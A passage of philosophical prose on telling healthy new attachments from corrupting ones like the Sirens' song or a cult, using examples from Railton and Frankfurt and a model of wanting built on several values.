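The test isn't enough, because the Sirens' song may really have been as beautiful as the sailors thought. The sailors went wrong because they stopped responding to anything else, including hunger. Daniel still notices when his knees hurt, and he would give up the hill if it did him serious harm, just as Railton's hedonist would give up his friend. So we should also ask whether a new love leaves a person able to care about other things and to change her mind.

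Frankfurt's love for his children seems to be an exception, since he suspects it would survive whatever they did, and few people would call that corruption. His love would resist correction, but it wouldn't blind him to the reasons against it. If his children became wicked and loving them was ruining his life, he could still see that.

To apply these tests, we need a model of wanting in which values change through experience. The model also has to include several values, so that a person can check the one she is revising against the others. A mind that pursued only reward would have no grounds for criticising a drug that supplied it. The market model comes closer if its wants draw income from several outside sources, but we can't use it to decide which of these sources should count. Daniel would have to judge that by what he cares about at the time, such as his health or his friends.

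These checks can also fail together. A cult may cut a recruit off from his family, fill his evenings and teach him to distrust his doubts. By the time he decides whether joining was a good idea, he may have no other attachments left to judge it by.
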